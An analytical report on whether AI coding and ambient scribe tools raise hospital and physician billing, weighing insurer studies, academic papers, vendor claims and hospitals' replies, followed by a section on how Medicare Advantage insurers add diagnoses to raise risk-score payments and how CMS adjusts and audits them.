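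So the new cases were milder on average. This could mean that the added codes were unsupported, or that real anaemia was being recorded more completely. A woman can have acute blood-loss anaemia without needing a transfusion, and doctors treat many such women with iron. Clinicians are also least likely to forget the diagnosis in a woman who needed a transfusion, so previously unrecorded cases would mostly have been mild.

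The strongest evidence of unsupported codes is one Blue Cross plan's audit of a single hospital system, where the share of maternity stays coded D62 (acute blood loss anemia) had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The plan's reviewers, including an obstetrician, found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria. On those figures, valid D62 codes appeared on less than 4.7 percent of maternity stays in 2024. If every 2022 code was valid, valid codes accounted for less than 1.8 points of the 20.6-point increase.

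The plan picked this system because it was one of the largest outliers in the country, so the result is weak evidence about other hospitals. The brief gives neither the number of cases nor the criteria, and an insurer benefits from strict criteria. The audit also had no comparison group. Other hospitals code D62 in about 8 percent of maternity stays, well above the 4.7 percent at this system in which the code passed the audit. Unless the outlier's patients bleed less than most or its doctors missed many real cases, the same reviewers would probably have rejected a substantial share of the codes at other hospitals too.

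### Hospitals chosen for their growth

Sorting hospitals by how much a code grew guarantees that one group will show growth, and chance alone can make that growth look large. Suppose each hospital bills 25 maternity stays a quarter, and every stay has a constant 8 percent chance of carrying D62. If an analyst selects the hospitals whose rate was at least 30 percent higher in the last quarter than in the first, their combined rate will appear to rise from 4.4 to 11.9 percent, almost exactly the published pattern.

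Chance cannot explain the published figures, however. In the imaginary case, the remaining hospitals would appear to fall from about 10 to 5.5 percent, offsetting the apparent rise in the high-growth group. The real ones rose slightly, so the rate for all hospitals went up by 2.5 points. Many of the real hospitals are also much larger than the imaginary ones, which leaves less room for chance. The smallest had just over 250 maternity stays, or about 21 a quarter if the count covers the three years. Selection probably exaggerates the contrast between the two groups, but a real increase remains. The averages imply that the high-growth hospitals had a little over a quarter of the maternity stays and accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase.

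Those hospitals also started from half the rate of the others. About half of their rise, from 4.0 to 8.2 percent, only brought them level. Hospitals can reasonably call that half catching up, but the rise from 8.2 to 12.3 percent needs another explanation.

The timing does not fit well with the claim that AI caused the rise. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as the period before significant AI adoption. But in the tenth of hospitals where overall severity grew most, the share of stays with a CC or MCC had already risen from 46.8 to 54.2 percent by the end of 2023, roughly level with the 53.5 percent at other hospitals. That was more than half of the total rise, and the share grew no faster per year afterwards. These hospitals pulled ahead of the others only in 2024 and early 2025, and this later part of the rise is more likely to be an effect of the tools.

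Nobody recorded which hospitals used AI or when they started. Wennberg and colleagues rely on adoption surveys and on press releases from vendors and health systems. In one survey of 43 respondents in autumn 2024, 60 percent were testing or using ambient scribes and 45 percent were testing or using autonomous coding. Such figures show that the tools were spreading, but a hospital in the high-growth group may have had no AI, and one in the comparison group may have used it extensively.

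*Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, a companion article from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, goes a little further. Its analysts looked at hospitals that had announced their use of AI, or whose vendors had. One hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after the announcement, compared with 0.9 percent for others in its state. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers one facility, and the article does not explain how the analysts chose it. They then looked across the country for hospitals that "followed the same patterns we see in known AI adopters". That step is circular, because if analysts infer AI use from rising bills, the two will always appear together.

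The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, reports that $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. HFMA (2026) treats the $2.3 billion total as covering the study's three years. Becker's *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions* notes that the association presents this as the first public data linking hospitals' use of AI to higher costs. The link is a correlation over time between those two trends, so the dollar estimates don't establish that AI caused the spending.

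### One year or three

The association has published two different time periods for the estimated $22 million of additional maternity spending it attributes to code D62. Wennberg and colleagues give the figure "over the timeline of this analysis", which is three years, but the companion article gives it as "in one year". Becker's repeats the one-year version, while Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) and Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) use the study period.

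The method gives some support to reading the $22 million as a one-year figure. Wennberg and colleagues priced the 2024–2025 stays as billed, then again with the 2022–2023 mix of complex and simple stays, and attributed the difference to coding. If each period is 12 months long, the $22 million is the excess for the later year.

A rough calculation can check both versions. The plans in the analysis have about 62 million members, who would have roughly 660,000 births a year at the national birth rate. A 2.5-point increase in the share of births coded D62 would then add about 16,500 codes in the final year. If the $22 million covers only that year, it is about $1,300 per extra code. If it covers all three years, with the rate climbing gradually, it is closer to $700. The Medicare price difference is $581, and private insurers usually pay hospitals more than Medicare does, so either version is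 possible. Anyone who quotes the figure should mention that its period is uncertain.

Wennberg and colleagues also make a broader estimate. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and they attribute about a fifth of that, or 1.8 percentage points, to rising coding intensity without more care. The calculation holds the mix of stays at its earlier level, so it counts every later increase in severity as coding. Top-severity stays in five American states were growing by about 4 percent a year long before ambient scribes existed. Some of the 1.8 points would therefore have appeared without new software, and some may reflect sicker patients.

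### The $942 million estimate

The association published a larger estimate on September 24, 2026, based on inpatient claims from its member companies. It put the apparent cost to those companies at $942 million and attributed it to a steep rise in the number of patients whom hospitals recorded as complex cases, according to text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The figure is the extra cost for 2024 and 2025 combined, compared with 2023, according to the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). The plans cover over 100 million people, so this comes to less than $5 per member per year.

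About 70 percent of the sum, $653 million, came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into better-paid groups. The association argues that such diagnoses suit AI because software can derive them from single laboratory values. Its examples come from patients who had major bowel surgery. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, their recorded partial intestinal blockages rose by 55 percent and recorded acidosis, an excess of acid in the body, by 33 percent. Recorded anaemia also rose, but transfusions did not.

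A 55 percent rise is hard to judge without the underlying rates, since it could mean a move from 2 to 3 percent of patients or from 20 to 31. Transfusions can be used to check only the anaemia codes. To check the acidosis codes, an auditor would need patients' blood results, which claims don't contain. The comparison with 2023, like the March estimate, doesn't account for any trend that was already under way.

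The association's officials have been more cautious in interviews than the headlines suggest. Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools are "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny. Razia Hashmi, who oversees clinical affairs, asked why one of two similar hospitals treating similar patients would diverge from the other. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that she allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding more likely.

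Other insurers share her view. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm PwC in which nearly 70 percent of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising commercial costs for the following year. The survey measures insurers' beliefs, and most insurers know only their own claims.

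The $942 million is probably best read as an estimate of how much more private insurers paid because hospitals recorded patients as more severely ill after 2023. AI may have caused most of that increase or only a small part, and the claims data don't narrow the range.

### Scribes and doctors' bills in San Francisco

Studies of doctors have a large advantage over the insurers' hospital studies, because a health system knows exactly which of its doctors have a scribe and since when. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) offered scribes to about 2,000 attending physicians from August 2023. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 UCSF physicians up to April 2025. Of these, 698 took up a scribe and 867 did not.

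The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in each adopter's billing after adoption with the change among non-adopters over the same weeks. This cancels out the effects of a new payment rule and of stable differences between doctors, such as a habit of billing high. Billing in the two groups had moved in parallel before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible.

Physicians who adopted AI tools billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than non-adopters (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits a week (0.05 to 1.56). At Medicare's 2025 prices, the extra RVUs are worth $3,044 a year per physician. Insurers denied the two groups' claims equally often.

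The gain combines extra work with higher billing for the same work. UCSF reports increases of 5.8 percent in RVUs and 2.8 percent in visits, which is enough to separate the two.

1. Dividing 1.058 by 1.028 gives 1.029, so each visit brought in about 2.9 percent more.
2. If 1.81 units is 5.8 percent of the weekly total, physicians billed about 31.2 units a week before. If 0.80 visits is 2.8 percent, they had about 28.6 visits. That is 1.09 units per visit.
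3. The extra 0.80 visits at 1.09 units account for 0.87 units a week.
4. The other 0.94 units, slightly more than half of the gain, come from higher billing per visit.

Holmgren and colleagues also estimated the increase per visit directly, at 0.04 units (0.02 to 0.07). Over 29.4 visits a week, that is about 1.2 units, or two-thirds of the gain, though the confidence interval runs from a third to all of it. A fair summary is that the increase per visit accounts for half to two-thirds of the gain, or roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year per physician. Medicare's schedule assigns an established patient's visit 1.30 units of physician work at level 3 and 1.92 at level 4, so moving five or six visits in every hundred from level 3 to level 4 would be enough to produce this increase.

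These data don't show whether those five or six visits deserved the higher level. Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on whether the extra units reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding. The absence of extra denials is only weak evidence that the higher level was deserved, because an insurer would check the claim against a note the scribe drafted.

The physicians also chose whether to adopt the tool and when to use it. The parallel trends before adoption reduce the concern about self-selection, but a doctor might have started using a scribe in the same month she decided to see more patients. Adjusting for visit length and time-based billing could also hide part of the effect, since a scribe may change both. The study covers one academic system and no hospital stays, so it can't confirm or refute the insurers' figures for DRGs.

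### A network where nearly every doctor got a scribe

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a paper for a July 2026 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a much larger effect. It compares physicians in an academic network with six hospitals, which gave them access to Abridge's scribe at different times from May 2024, using those still waiting as the comparison group for those who already had access. This design is less open to self-selection than UCSF's because the network set the dates and did not tell physicians in advance. The paper measures the effect of having access, whether or not a physician used the scribe.

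Access to AI tools added five to six appointments per physician each month and about three visits at level 4 or 5. Work RVUs, the part of the payment that reflects the physician's own effort, rose by about 35 a month. Aslim and colleagues report this as 21 percent of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is 15 percent of 226.8, so at least one of their three numbers must be wrong.

The parts are hard to reconcile with the total. If all three extra high-level visits were at level 5, which carries 2.80 work units, and the other two or three extra visits were at level 3, they would add about 12 units together. The remaining 23 units would have to come from procedures, moves between levels 4 and 5, or other services that the paper does not break down.

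Aslim and colleagues also interpret the extra high-level visits as a shift towards more complex care. But in Trilliant Health's data on six large systems, 53 to 73 percent of established patients' visits were at level 4 or 5 in 2024. If the network Aslim and colleagues studied is similar, five or six extra visits with the usual mix would include about three at those levels. The increase in high-level visits is therefore consistent with more visits and no change in the mix.

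They argue that a scribe captures a visit more completely, and conclude that the shift reflects care actually delivered rather than an increase in coding intensity. They did not check any codes against charts. Their argument also depends on defining coding intensity narrowly. If doctors used to undercode these visits and now code them correctly, recorded severity has risen for the same patients, which is an increase in coding intensity, though a justified one.

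In the notes they kept, the physicians left about 83 percent of the scribe's text unedited, and that share grew as they gained experience. If the scribe tends to use wording that supports a higher billing level, few of these edits would remove it. Abridge provided administrative support for the study, and the paper is preliminary, with the full analysis of the health records still to come.

### What vendors advertise

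Vendors publish even higher figures, several of which Wennberg and colleagues collected in the exhibits to their brief. These are marketing claims, and the vendors choose which customers to feature, but they show what hospitals believe they are buying.

| Vendor | Advertised result |
|---|---|
| Ambience | $13,000 more per clinician per year |
| Ambience | 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health |
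| Arintra | 5.1% more revenue at Mercyhealth |
| SmarterDx | $5.3 million more per year at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences |
| SmarterDx | $11.3 million more per year at McLaren Health Care |

Ambience's figure of $13,000 is more than four times UCSF's $3,044. Private insurers' higher prices could explain some of the difference, since UCSF used Medicare prices. The choice of customers could explain more, as could a simple before-and-after comparison, which would credit the software with changes that would have happened anyway. Ambience's claimed 4 percent increase in complexity is not far from the 2.9 percent increase per visit at UCSF.

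Vendors and insurers agree that AI tools raise bills, and in places they agree roughly on how much. They disagree about whether the earlier bills were right. Vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA) offers several explanations for rising severity that don't involve AI. The population is getting older, and chronic disease is more common. Simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics, so the patients who remain in hospital are sicker on average. Coding guidelines have also changed. The AHA estimates that the hospital case-mix index rose by about 5 percent from 2019 to 2024, and that caring for sicker patients explains 19 percent of the growth in hospital expenses over those years.

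These trends are real and may well explain much of the slow rise in severity at ordinary hospitals. But the case-mix index is weak evidence for that explanation, because it also rises when coding becomes more intense.

Population ageing and the shift of care out of hospital do not explain the rise in D62, the code for anaemia after acute blood loss, well. Few maternity patients are elderly, and childbirth did not move out of hospital over the three years. Ageing would also affect all hospitals, but nearly all of the increase happened at hospitals with about a quarter of the maternity stays. One of these hospitals might have started taking high-risk referrals, but so many are unlikely to have done so at once.

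Past undercoding would be a better justification for higher bills. Trilliant Health suggests that doctors used to code too low because their notes were incomplete, they coded badly, or they feared prosecution under the False Claims Act. Small studies of trainees and family doctors have found more undercoding than overcoding. If AI scribes remove the causes of undercoding, bills should rise, but insurers would only be paying what they already owed.

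### Testing the undercoding argument

If software is correcting past undercoding, coding levels should rise most among the hospitals and doctors that coded lowest, and their levels should move closer to everyone else's. This can be partly checked with Trilliant Health's figures on the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 in the six systems with scribes.

| System | Established patients, 2018 | Rise by 2024 | New patients, 2018 | Rise by 2024 |
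|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40.9% | +11.8 points | 42.9% | +14.7 points |
| F | 47.8% | +9.9 | 43.7% | +16.5 |
| D | 50.4% | +9.8 | 44.5% | +19.2 |
| E | 56.6% | +8.0 | 47.5% | +19.5 |
| A | 59.8% | +7.4 | 51.3% | +13.5 |
| C | 65.3% | +7.6 | 60.5% | +19.5 |

For established patients, the pattern is close to what the argument predicts, and the gap between the highest and lowest systems narrowed from 24 to 20 points. The pattern is absent for new patients, where the gap widened from 18 to 22 points because System C already billed the most high-level visits in 2018 and its increase was as large as any other system's. Both columns span the 2021 visit-level reform, so the results may reflect six systems adapting to new rules more than the effect of scribes.

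Trilliant's figures by type of disease begin in 2021, but they can also be misleading. The largest increase for established patients, from 46.6 to 62.9 percent, was in a category that covers contacts with the health system for reasons other than a current illness. In 2021 that category included many short visits for Covid exposure and testing. When those visits disappeared, the category's average level would have risen even if the remaining visits were coded as before.

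D62 allows a sharper test, because growth that only corrects for missed cases should stop once a hospital records all its real ones. The high-growth hospitals went past the 8.2 percent rate at other hospitals, and the audited system reached 23.5 percent. Either most hospitals still miss many cases of anaemia, or the high-growth hospitals went past the correct rate. The audit supports the second explanation for one system. For the other high-growth hospitals, only their patients' blood results could show which explanation is right.

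According to Bot Mutiny, Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate ones that nobody captured before, while others "clinically just don't really matter" but still raise the payment. A hospital can validly code a mild anaemia that meets every criterion but needs no treatment. Insurers object because the payment for the higher tier is based on the cost of patients who, on average, needed more care. The hospital would win an audit of the code's validity but lose one that compared the code with the treatment given.

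Several kinds of evidence would separate the competing accounts, because each account predicts something different.

| Evidence | If patients are sicker | If software corrects undercoding | If software adds unsupported codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin after birth | Falls on average | Unchanged, and low in the newly coded women | Unchanged, and near normal in many of them |
| Births with low haemoglobin and no D62 | Similar share as before | Fewer | Little change |
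| D62 on births that already have an MCC | Rises | Rises | Rises less if the software ranks codes by revenue |
| Blind review of newly coded charts | Most pass | Most pass | Many fail |

Insurers could publish the third row now because it needs only claims data. The other rows need laboratory results or charts from hospitals with known adoption dates and from similar hospitals without the software. Reviewers should not know which hospital or year a chart comes from, and they should set their criteria before they start. They also need to read charts without the D62 code, since an audit of D62 claims alone can find overcoding but not undercoding.

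Such a study could be small. If 80 percent of D62 codes were valid at hospitals without the software and 60 percent at hospitals with it, reviewing about 80 charts from each group would usually detect the difference. The plan that audited the outlier system has already done this kind of work for one hospital.

The recording is the best material for studying doctors' visits, but the Wisconsin trial did not use recordings as its standard. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps audio and transcripts for only 30 days, so researchers would have to arrange access in advance.

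Researchers at the University of Minnesota are conducting a national study of AI and billing. It could include many health systems with different vendors and adoption dates, whereas the two university studies each cover a single system and the insurers' studies lack adoption dates.

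## Diagnoses as revenue for insurers

When a hospital records more severe illness, the patient's insurer pays more. But in Medicare Advantage, the government pays the insurer more when a longer list of diagnoses makes a member appear sicker. Some of the companies that accuse hospitals of inflating their codes therefore have a reason to add codes of their own. Medicare will pay Medicare Advantage plans about $615 billion in 2026, an average of $16,242 per member, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026).

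### One member with and without a second diagnosis

MedPAC shows what a diagnosis is worth with the example, in 2022 prices, of an 80-year-old man who is not on Medicaid.

| What Medicare knows about him | Payment for the year |
|---|---|
| Age and sex only | $6,726 |
| Diabetes without complications as well | $8,010 |
| Vascular disease as well | $11,630 |

The vascular diagnosis raises the payment by $3,620, or 45 percent, whether or not the insurer spends anything treating it. The 20 most common HCCs, the diagnosis groups that raise a risk score, each add about $3,400 a year on average.

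CMS also divides every score by a normalisation factor, which keeps the average for traditional Medicare at 1.0 even as its patients' recorded illness increases. The factor for 2027 is 1.079, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). CMS then reduces the result by 5.9 percent because private plans record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare.

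Suppose a member has an uncorrected score of 0.80 and the base rate is $1,200 a month (both invented). The corrected score is 0.80 ÷ 1.079 × 0.941, or about 0.698, and the insurer receives about $10,050 a year. One more HCC worth 0.30 raises the corrected score to 0.959 and the payment to about $13,810. The corrections reduce the value of that HCC by about an eighth, but the insurer still gains about $3,800 a year by finding it.

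Members share in the gain from higher risk scores. Each insurer bids the amount it needs to cover a member's care, and Medicare compares the bid with a ceiling that rises with the risk score. If the bid is lower, the insurer usually receives 65 or 70 percent of the difference as a rebate, most of which goes to extra benefits such as dental care or lower premiums. In a second example from MedPAC, three plans cover identical people whose care costs $900 a month. The plan that codes them at a risk score of 0.97 gets a rebate of $15 a month per member, and the plan that codes them at 1.03 gets $52. The third plan also codes them at 0.97 but has the highest quality rating, and it gets $49. So an insurer that provides better care can still lose customers to one that codes more intensively.

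### How insurers find diagnoses

Medicare pays for a diagnosis only if the medical record supports it and it comes from a hospital stay, a hospital outpatient visit or a face-to-face visit with a clinician. Insurers have several ways to find diagnoses that doctors' claims leave out.

In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks a member about their conditions at a yearly check-up or on a home visit the insurer arranges. In a chart review, the insurer's staff or software rereads existing notes to find diagnoses the doctor wrote down but did not put on the claim. MedPAC counted the HCCs from each source in 2022 and estimated how much they added to payments in 2023.

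| | Health risk assessments | Chart reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one HCC from this source | 7.7 million | 12.0 million |
| HCCs identified | 17.1 million | 33.2 million |
| HCCs that appeared in no other record that year | 5.7 million | 9.0 million |
| Payments for those HCCs | $15 billion | $24 billion |

Each HCC in the third row was worth about $2,600 to $2,700. No doctor or hospital reported treating the condition that year, so these members either did not need treatment, needed it but did not receive it, or did not have the condition. MedPAC estimates that the two sources together account for about $34 billion, which is somewhat less than the sum of the separate estimates and about half of the total difference in coding between private plans and traditional Medicare.

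About 80 percent of the assessment money came from check-ups, although home visits receive most of the criticism. Paul Jacobs (*Health Affairs*, 2024) also studied home assessments and chart reviews, and his estimates are similar to MedPAC's in size and in growth from 2016 to 2021. Brookings (2026) cites his finding that chart reviews in which the insurer does not say which visit the diagnosis came from had raised average risk scores by 1.8 percent as of 2021.

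Software helps insurers decide where to look for missing diagnoses. It might flag a patient who is prescribed insulin but has no diabetes diagnosis on record, or one whose diagnosis from two years ago is absent from this year's claims. MedPAC reports that some plans and vendors appear to use artificial intelligence to select the charts most likely to bring in revenue. Its sources include Optum, which belongs to the same group as the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and Blue Health Intelligence, a data company linked to the Blue Cross plans. Several lawsuits allege that insurers used chart reviews to add diagnoses but not to check the ones they had already submitted. Some hospital software also looks for diagnoses to add without checking existing ones.

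Some insurers also send doctors a form that lists suspected diagnoses, ask them to confirm the diagnoses, and pay for each completed form or each diagnosis. If a doctors' group receives a share of the insurer's revenue, it gains from every added HCC without a special fee. MedPAC cites a 2025 working paper on doctors who joined corporate primary care practices, many of which work under such contracts. Their Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores were 25 percent higher after two years and 35 percent higher after five, but the patients did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. The doctors may have been recording illnesses they already treated, but they were probably not finding much untreated disease.

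Ambient scribes add diagnoses during the visit. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky cite a 14 percent increase in HCC diagnoses per visit at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure published by its scribe vendor, Abridge. They also cite a study at Texas Oncology in which documented diagnoses rose from an average of 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Risk scores would rise less than these figures suggest, because an HCC counts once a year no matter how many visits record it. MedPAC's figures on the sources of diagnoses end with visits in 2022, before most clinics had an ambient scribe.

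### How much higher the scores are

People in private plans may differ in health from people in traditional Medicare, so a simple comparison of their risk scores can't isolate the effect of coding. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by tracking the average score of whole counties as the share of people in private plans changed. If healthy people move into private plans, each group's average changes but the county's does not. If private plans record more illness in the same people, the county's average rises as the plans grow. For example, if private plans raise scores by 10 percent and the true average is 1.0 in both groups, the county's average will be 1.03 when 30 percent of people are in private plans and 1.05 when half are.

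Geruso and Layton estimated that the diagnosis-based part of the risk score was 6 to 16 percent higher in private plans than it would have been for the same people in traditional Medicare. The estimate would be too high if private plans grew fastest where people were becoming sicker. It would also be affected if doctors changed how they coded traditional Medicare patients after learning to code more fully for the plans. NBER's *Upcoding*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, puts the 2014 cost at $10.5 billion without the government's correction and $2 billion with it.

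MedPAC compares the risk scores of private-plan members with those of people in traditional Medicare who match them on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution, and attributes any remaining difference to coding. As MedPAC (2026) acknowledges, this method assumes that private-plan members are no sicker than these traits predict. MedPAC found that accounting for additional characteristics changed the results little. Three recent studies that used other methods or data found slightly larger differences than MedPAC did, including 17.4 and 18.6 percent for 2021.

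MedPAC estimated that scores were 17 percent too high in 2023 and 14 percent too high in 2024, and it projects 10 percent for 2026. After the 5.9 percent reduction, a score that is 10 percent too high is still about 4 percent too high (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035), which will cost Medicare $22 billion in 2026. Removing the whole excess would take a 9.3 percent reduction.

The American Hospital Association still quotes the $40 billion from MedPAC's 2025 report, but MedPAC has since lowered its estimate for 2025 to $28 billion because scores under a new risk model were lower than it had expected and coding grew more slowly after the pandemic. Both the 2025 and 2026 figures are projections, so they could change again. The $22 billion is not the same as the $76 billion by which MedPAC thinks Medicare will overpay private plans in 2026. About $57 billion of that overpayment comes from favourable selection,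 which means that private plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, even without any extra coding.

### An equal cut for unequal coders

Since 2010, the law has required CMS to reduce private Medicare plans' risk scores. The reduction was 3.41 percent through 2013. Congress then set a minimum that rose in steps to 5.9 percent in 2018. CMS may make a larger reduction than the minimum but never has.

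Every insurer's scores get the same cut, however it codes. After the cut, an insurer that codes 20 percent above traditional Medicare still has scores about 13 percent too high, and one that codes exactly like traditional Medicare has scores 6 percent too low. In 2024 eight insurers averaged more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare. About half of all insurers, which together covered 16 percent of members, coded so little extra that they lost money from the cut. As with the cuts to hospital rates after the 2008 reform, the safest response for an insurer that codes little extra is to code more.

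CMS kept the minimum reduction for 2027 and said its own analysis had found it sufficient, but it gave no estimate of the difference in coding in its reply to critics. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* argues that the reduction is probably too small. CMS's January proposals implied that the difference would fall by 2.4 percentage points in 2027, less than the roughly 4 points that MedPAC found remaining. CMS later dropped one of those proposals, an updated risk model. CMS (2026) also expected in January that the underlying trend in coding would raise private plans' scores by 2.45 percent in 2027.

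### A new list of paying diagnoses

V28, the risk model that CMS phased in by thirds from 2024 to 2026, has worked better. It removed or limited the diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. One was angina, which the fifth of plans with the most intensive coding had recorded 2.5 times as often. CMS also gave diabetes the same value with or without complications, because plans had reported far more of the complicated kind.

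MedPAC calculated the 2024 scores under both models and found that the excess over traditional Medicare was about 18 percent under the old model and 9 percent under V28. The reduction was largest, 23 percentage points, for the insurers that had coded most intensively, and close to zero for those that had coded below traditional Medicare. Results for individual insurers were less consistent. Three with an excess between 14.5 and 14.9 percent under the old model had 8.6, 0.5 and 11.8 percent under V28.

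Insurers may learn to code for the new list. Coding intensity grew faster for a time after a similar revision began in 2014, but MedPAC has only one year of scores under V28 and can't yet tell whether this is happening again. The change has not stopped insurers from offering extra benefits, since the average rebate reached a record $222 a month per member in 2026.

### Audits that recover little

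CMS also audits insurers by comparing diagnoses with medical records. Its audits of 2007 data found overpayments of well over 10 percent in most of the contracts it examined. It recovered only $13.7 million from 37 contracts, because it reclaimed money only for the 201 members it had sampled in each. That is about $1,840 per sampled member. If a contract had 50,000 members with the same average error, the overpayment would be about $92 million and CMS would recover about $370,000. CMS did not audit data from the next three years.

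In 2023 CMS issued a rule that allowed it to apply the error rate in a sample of members to a larger group, starting with payments for 2018. The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because of how CMS had adopted it. CMS filed a notice of appeal. It has also increased the number of contracts it audits from 58 for 2018 to 355 for 2019. But in each contract it will now examine only the tenth of members whose scores it expects an audit to lower most.

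In similar audits of at least 30 contracts, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that medical records did not support 70 percent of the diagnoses checked. The auditors chose diagnoses they considered at high risk of being miscoded, so this rate does not apply to diagnoses in general. Codes for acute stroke were wrong 96 percent of the time when a doctor's visit was the only record of the stroke. The right code was usually a history of stroke, which adds nothing to the payment.

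Even a perfect audit would leave much of the $22 billion in place. Auditors check whether the record supports a diagnosis, but MedPAC also counts properly documented diagnoses that traditional Medicare would not have recorded. An AI scribe could therefore reduce an insurer's audit errors while raising its risk scores.

### Diagnoses found only by chart review

From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer has not linked to a particular visit, unless the member was with a different Medicare Advantage insurer the year before. Because payments for 2027 depend on visits in 2026, the rule already affects what insurers record. In 2023 insurers submitted 88.8 million of these unlinked reviews. CMS could not match about 85 percent of them to a visit with the same patient and provider within three days.

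Insurers can still be paid for a diagnosis from a chart review if they link the review to a visit. Brookings says CMS's estimate of the rule's effect seems to assume that insurers will recapture only a small fraction of the lost diagnoses this way, unless unlinked reviews have become much more important since 2021. That assumption looks optimistic, since software that can find a diagnosis in a note can usually also identify the visit it came from. CMS says it designed the rule to make sure that each diagnosis comes from a documented service, not to lower scores by any particular amount.

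CMS will also stop counting diagnoses from audio-only appointments, but it expects this to have no effect on average scores. Diagnoses that appear only in health risk assessments will still count, although MedPAC has advised Congress since 2016 to exclude them.

### What the recent cases establish

Kaiser Permanente, which runs both a health plan and medical groups, agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims about its Medicare Advantage diagnoses. In a 2021 complaint, the Justice Department had alleged that Kaiser pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after visits, sometimes many months later. Aetna settled separate upcoding allegations for $117.7 million in March 2026. No court decided whether the allegations against either company were true.

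In May 2026 Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare, accusing it of defrauding MassHealth, the state's Medicaid programme, of $100 million. The case is evidence about how an insurer may behave when diagnoses raise its payments, but not about Medicare's losses. Senate Judiciary Committee staff have also published a report on insurers' risk-score practices. They can obtain company documents that researchers never see, but nobody tests their conclusions at trial.

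The AHA uses such cases to argue that insurers want their members to look sick when the government is paying and healthy when a hospital sends a bill. Hospitals stand to gain from this argument, but the incentives it describes are real, though insurers may still be right about hospital coding.

### Whether the extra diagnoses are real

Insurers say they find real illness that traditional Medicare misses. This is plausible because traditional Medicare pays most doctors by the procedure, which gives them little reason to list every chronic condition. MedPAC itself names incomplete coding in traditional Medicare as one cause of the difference. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky add that fuller records could lead to earlier treatment.

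The industry also disputes MedPAC's numbers. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), by the insurers' trade association AHIP, argues that CMS rejected them by keeping the reduction at 5.9 percent. This is weak evidence, since CMS has chosen the minimum reduction every year, whatever the estimates were. Buck's *MedPAC* (2026), a memorandum for the Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for the programme, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. If that is the difference before the reduction, CMS is now underpaying insurers by about 4 percent, which would be hard to reconcile with its statement that the reduction is sufficient. If it is the difference that remains after the reduction, the disagreement with MedPAC is only about two points.

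Laboratory results provide a better test because they don't depend on what anyone chose to code. MedPAC describes a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues that used medical records and laboratory data to estimate how common several conditions actually were. After adjusting for age and sex, the study found that diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, while obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. But another study, using the data that set payments, found obesity 96 percent more often in private plans and stage 3 kidney disease 56 percent more often.

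These results support MedPAC's assumption that the two groups are about equally ill, at least for those conditions. But they do not show that the additional codes are false. If traditional Medicare records obesity in only half of its obese patients and private plans record it in nearly all of theirs, the codes will differ by about this much without any false diagnoses.

Even then, Medicare would pay too much, because it calculates the payment for each diagnosis from traditional Medicare's records. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people have a disease that costs $5,000 a year to treat, and that each person's other care costs $8,000 a year. If doctors in traditional Medicare record the disease in only 60 of the 100, the cost of treating the other 40 becomes part of the average for people without the diagnosis. The formula will then pay about $8,213 for each person and $4,787 more for each recorded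 case. A private plan that covers 1,000 such people and correctly records all 100 cases receives about $8.69 million for care that costs $8.5 million.

MedPAC's 2016 proposal would reduce this excess without anyone having to prove that a particular code is false. CMS would use two years of diagnoses from both private plans and traditional Medicare, so that a chronic condition would still count if a doctor failed to record it one year. It would drop diagnoses that appear only in health risk assessments, then apply a correction to remove the remaining difference. MedPAC has also suggested grouping insurers into tiers by how intensively they code, with the largest cut for the heaviest coders.

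## What models learn from billing codes

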